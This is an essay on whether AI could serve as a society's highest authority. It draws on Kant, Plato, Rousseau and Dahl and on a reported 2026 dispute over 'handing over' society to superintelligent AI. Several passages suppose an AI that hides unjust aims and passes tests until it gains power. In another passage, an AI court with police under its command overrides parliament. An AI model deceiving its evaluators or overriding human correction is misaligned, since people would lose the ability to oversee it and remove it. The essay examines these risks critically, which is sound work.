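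thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changing the document or who has to approve the changes. He also thinks it is too early to make the whole document hard to amend, because parts of it will turn out to be wrong. Anthropic could deal with both concerns by leaving most of it easy to change and protecting a few clauses, such as the ban on helping anyone seize power. Changing those could require public notice, a delay of several months and the consent of people outside the company.

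A government that dislikes an AI system's refusals could buy from another developer or train a downloadable model to obey. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore propose a law barring AI agents from sensitive government jobs unless they can be shown to follow the law. But the executive would have to enforce that law against itself, and Congress would need some way to stop a president who ignored it.

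The army's robots could be built to accept new software only if it is signed by several independent bodies, such as the developer, a court and a committee that includes the opposition. None would rank above the others, so they would check one another. In the officials' model, retraining the machines that do half the work raises the value of an illegal policy from 0.16 to 2, which gives a ruler a strong motive to capture the bodies that sign. He would need to bribe or threaten only a handful of people, instead of thousands of reluctant soldiers.

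## Whether an AI could be the highest authority

A ruler who can bribe the people who approve an army's software can bribe their supervisors too, so some writers on AI conclude that the chain of supervision should not end with a human being. Kant's fourth premise was that every available master is human. In 1784 he wrote that the highest master should be "just in himself, and yet a man", and called this the hardest task of all. The second condition, being human, would not apply to an AI.

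### A master without selfish impulses

The idea of a non-human ruler is much older than AI. In Plato's *Laws*, an Athenian tells a story about the god Kronos, who knew that no human being can hold absolute power without becoming arrogant and unjust. Kronos therefore put spirits in charge of cities, just as we put people, not oxen, in charge of oxen. The Athenian says the closest we can come to this now is to obey the law. Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that discovering the best rules for a society would take an intelligence that saw all the human passions without feeling any of them. Kant did not rule out such beings, admitting in a footnote to his remark about crooked wood that we do not know how things stand with the inhabitants of other planets.

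AI researchers have discussed machines in this role for over twenty years. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the word "sovereign" for an AI that pursues broad aims on its own initiative, rather than only answering questions or carrying out commands.

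The case for an AI ruler starts from Kant's explanation that people break the law because selfish impulses tempt them to exempt themselves. An AI has no children to promote and no old age to provide for, so it might lack those impulses unless its training had produced something similar. Copies of one system could judge every case, and inspectors could check that it treats a minister and a farm worker alike by changing only the name on the file. Unlike a king, it could also be tested in thousands of invented crises before it took office.

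The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against Against Handover*, would make robot soldiers loyal to democracy itself and not to any person or group. If they obey the president, he argues, the president can stage a coup, and if the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs must also agree to every order, they and the president can seize power together. He accepts that his proposal hands the foundation of the state to AI, but points out that democracies already depend on soldiers who believe in democracy, and calls the AI version "just more final".

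Alexander's later proposals go further. In one, voters may elect an AI as president if it is wiser and more honest than the human candidates. The last, quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), is to build a godlike AI, make sure that it is good, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Alexander replies to Kant that a woodworking machine can cut perfect right angles, whatever people are like. But anybody can check a right angle with a set square, and we have no similar instrument for checking whether something is just.

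### The dispute of November 2026

The idea caused a public quarrel soon after Anthropic listed on the stock market. On 25 November Axios published a report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Her unnamed sources said that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Supporters compare this to driving, arguing that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also mentioned an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

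Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written a few days earlier, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future". Neither man named Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Altman had also called curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch".

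Dario Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. In his full post, printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed that it makes better decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not trade self-determination for efficiency. He thought this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

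Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said he had mixed views on task-specific AI, because automation can save lives but can also destroy jobs or let AI improve itself too fast. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

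In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's essays and other Anthropic leaders' statements that Amodei supports a handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that his denial matches his earlier public statements. The denial is also compatible with much of what Axios reported, since a chief executive can reject a view that many of his staff hold.

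The executives' beliefs may matter less than competition between their companies. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies the long-term future, calls the expectation that AI will end up in charge the "silent consensus". He told an audience at Harvard that people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he imagines a company whose human managers only slow the AI down, so its owners let the AI run the company to keep up with rivals. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose control without anyone deciding that they should. Ball rejects this future, but Mowshowitz complains that critics of a handover have no stable alternative except not building superintelligent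 AI.

Amodei's distinction works well for cars, where the passenger chooses the destination and everyone agrees that crashes are bad. It works less well for an AI that a minister asks to divide a hospital budget, because completing that task also means deciding whose treatment matters most. Whether the AI governs the hospitals depends largely on whether the minister can still change the result.

### Could anyone know that it was just?

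An unjust AI that wanted power would have a strong reason to behave well until it gained that power. Auditors can search for hidden aims, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* concedes that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Nobody can verify a human ruler either. Voters choose a president after hearing some speeches, and cannot inspect his brain or test him in a thousand emergencies. A defender of AI rule can fairly ask why a machine should have to meet a higher standard. It should because voters who choose the wrong president can correct the mistake if they can remove him.

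An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether people can remove an AI that governs them. Suppose that one human government in ten is seriously unjust and does 1 unit of harm a year, while the rest do none, so the average is 0.1 units a year. Suppose also that a just AI would do no harm, but an unjust AI that nobody could remove would do 20 units a year, because people could not resist it. The AI is then the better choice only if the chance that it is unjust is below 0.1/20, or 0.5 percent. If people could remove the AI as easily as a government, so that an unjust one also did only 1 unit of harm a year, any chance below 10 percent would be good enough.

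Confidence of the first kind is very hard to get. By the usual statistical rule, 600 passes in a row would give an inspector 95 percent confidence that the AI fails fewer than one in 200 such tests. But an AI that recognised the tests could pass all 600 and still behave differently once in office. No test can fully reproduce the conditions of supreme power, because the testers can always switch the system off.

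### The people who maintain it

If engineers can change what an AI values, whoever directs the engineers can rule through it. Anthropic and a nonprofit convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) objects that the exercise was little more than market research, because the company alone decides whether and how to use such advice. The article also quotes Amodei, who suggests some form of joint oversight by several democratic governments because he thinks one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company. That might be a good arrangement, but the AI would then work for the governments, which would be the highest authority.

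The makers could instead give up the power to change the AI. Rousseau wanted something similar from his lawgiver, who would draft a people's laws but take no part in governing. An AI that nobody could alter would have no human master, but nobody could correct its mistakes or remove a secret loyalty that an engineer had planted in it. A defender of AI rule therefore has to choose between leaving somebody with power over the AI and trusting that its makers got everything right.

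Like the mechanics of a robot army, the technicians who supplied the AI with electricity and repairs would also have some power over it.

### Kant on benevolent rulers

Even if the AI were good and nobody controlled it, Kant would have objected to its ruling people as a father rules his children. In 1793 he described a government of this kind, whose subjects depend on the ruler's judgment of how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. He called this "the greatest conceivable despotism", even if the ruler is benevolent. People disagree about what happiness is, and Kant thought each person may seek it in his own way so long as he leaves others free to do the same.

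*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), a reply to Alexander and others, similarly objects to a future in which "loving, paternalistic intelligences" do everything essential.

Alexander reasonably answers that the state is a service provider that helps people achieve their own aims, and that a robot legislator is no more objectionable than a robot that collects the rubbish. An AI that enforced everybody's rights and otherwise left people alone would not be paternal in Kant's sense, unlike one instructed to arrange the world as it saw fit, which would make people depend on its opinion of what was good for them.

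Kant also held that nobody can sign away all his rights, since he would lose the right to make contracts and so undo the contract he had just made. This is a weaker argument than it seems against a referendum that put an AI in power permanently, because Kant thought people keep their rights against a human ruler even though they have no right to remove him. He would therefore have struggled to object to the AI merely because its rule would be permanent. The better objection is that the voters might be wrong about the AI.

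### Dahl on guardianship

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl examined the case for rule by the wise, which he called guardianship and traced to Plato. Guardians would need to know what is good for the public, be disposed to pursue it, and have the technical knowledge to achieve it. Dahl argued that nobody can be relied on to have all three. Technical experts do not qualify, because most important decisions also require judgements that science cannot settle about what matters and which risks are worth taking.

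AI already surpasses most experts in some fields, which makes Dahl's point about technical knowledge less reassuring, but it has done little to weaken the rest of his argument. Mathematicians can check an AI's proof of a theorem, but there is no proof to check if it concludes that a country should accept slower growth to protect its villages, and an excellent record in mathematics is poor evidence that this conclusion is right.

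The most promising reply is to avoid having a single guardian. In the version Alexander calls a "Parliament of Angels", each citizen has an AI representative that learns her political views and votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate. She can override it whenever she likes. The AI does not need to know what is good for everybody, because the citizens supply the aims. Dahl accepted that people can sensibly leave many decisions to experts, as patients do with doctors, while keeping the final say. Citizens would keep the final say in this parliament as long as the overrides worked and they understood enough to know when to use them.

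### A court that commands the police

Suppose a country replaces its highest court with an AI that publishes its reasons. Parliament can overturn any of its judgments by a majority vote, and the police answer to a minister. The AI rules that a new tax is unconstitutional, but parliament disagrees and overturns the judgment, so officials go on collecting the tax. If the AI was right, people will keep paying an unconstitutional tax until they elect a better parliament.

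Now suppose that everything is the same except that the constitution also puts the police under the court's command, so ministers can no longer ignore its judgments. The AI makes the same ruling about the tax, and parliament again votes to overturn it. This time the AI rules that the vote was invalid because members did not have enough notice, and it sends police to close the tax offices. The AI may be right about the notice too, but parliament can now overturn a judgment only if the AI accepts that the vote was valid.

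In the first country, the AI is a very influential adviser with the final say on most legal questions, but like Hamilton's judges, it is not a top official. In the second, it is a top official, even though parliament keeps the constitutional right to overrule it. Human officers might still refuse to close the tax offices, but machines that obeyed the court would close them.

People could also lose the first arrangement slowly. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A parliament that could not follow the AI's reasoning would not know which judgments to overturn, and if it had not overturned one for thirty years, it might not dare to. The parliament would need to keep staff who can do the work without AI, as an automated tax office would.

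Authority that people can revoke has a drawback, because a parliament that can overturn a court's bad judgment can also overturn a good one that protects an unpopular minority. Requiring two votes several months apart would make judgments harder to overturn, and parliament would still have the final say, provided that the police did not take orders from the court.

Alexander's soldiers, the machines loyal to democracy, are a mixed case. Voters could still replace the president and change the laws, but they could not change the soldiers' understanding of what democracy requires. If two candidates both claimed to have won an election, the soldiers would have to decide which to obey. A human army might split or hesitate, while copies of one model would probably all reach the same decision, right or wrong. Lawmakers could tell the machines in advance to accept a particular human court's ruling,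 but that court would then command the army until the dispute ended.
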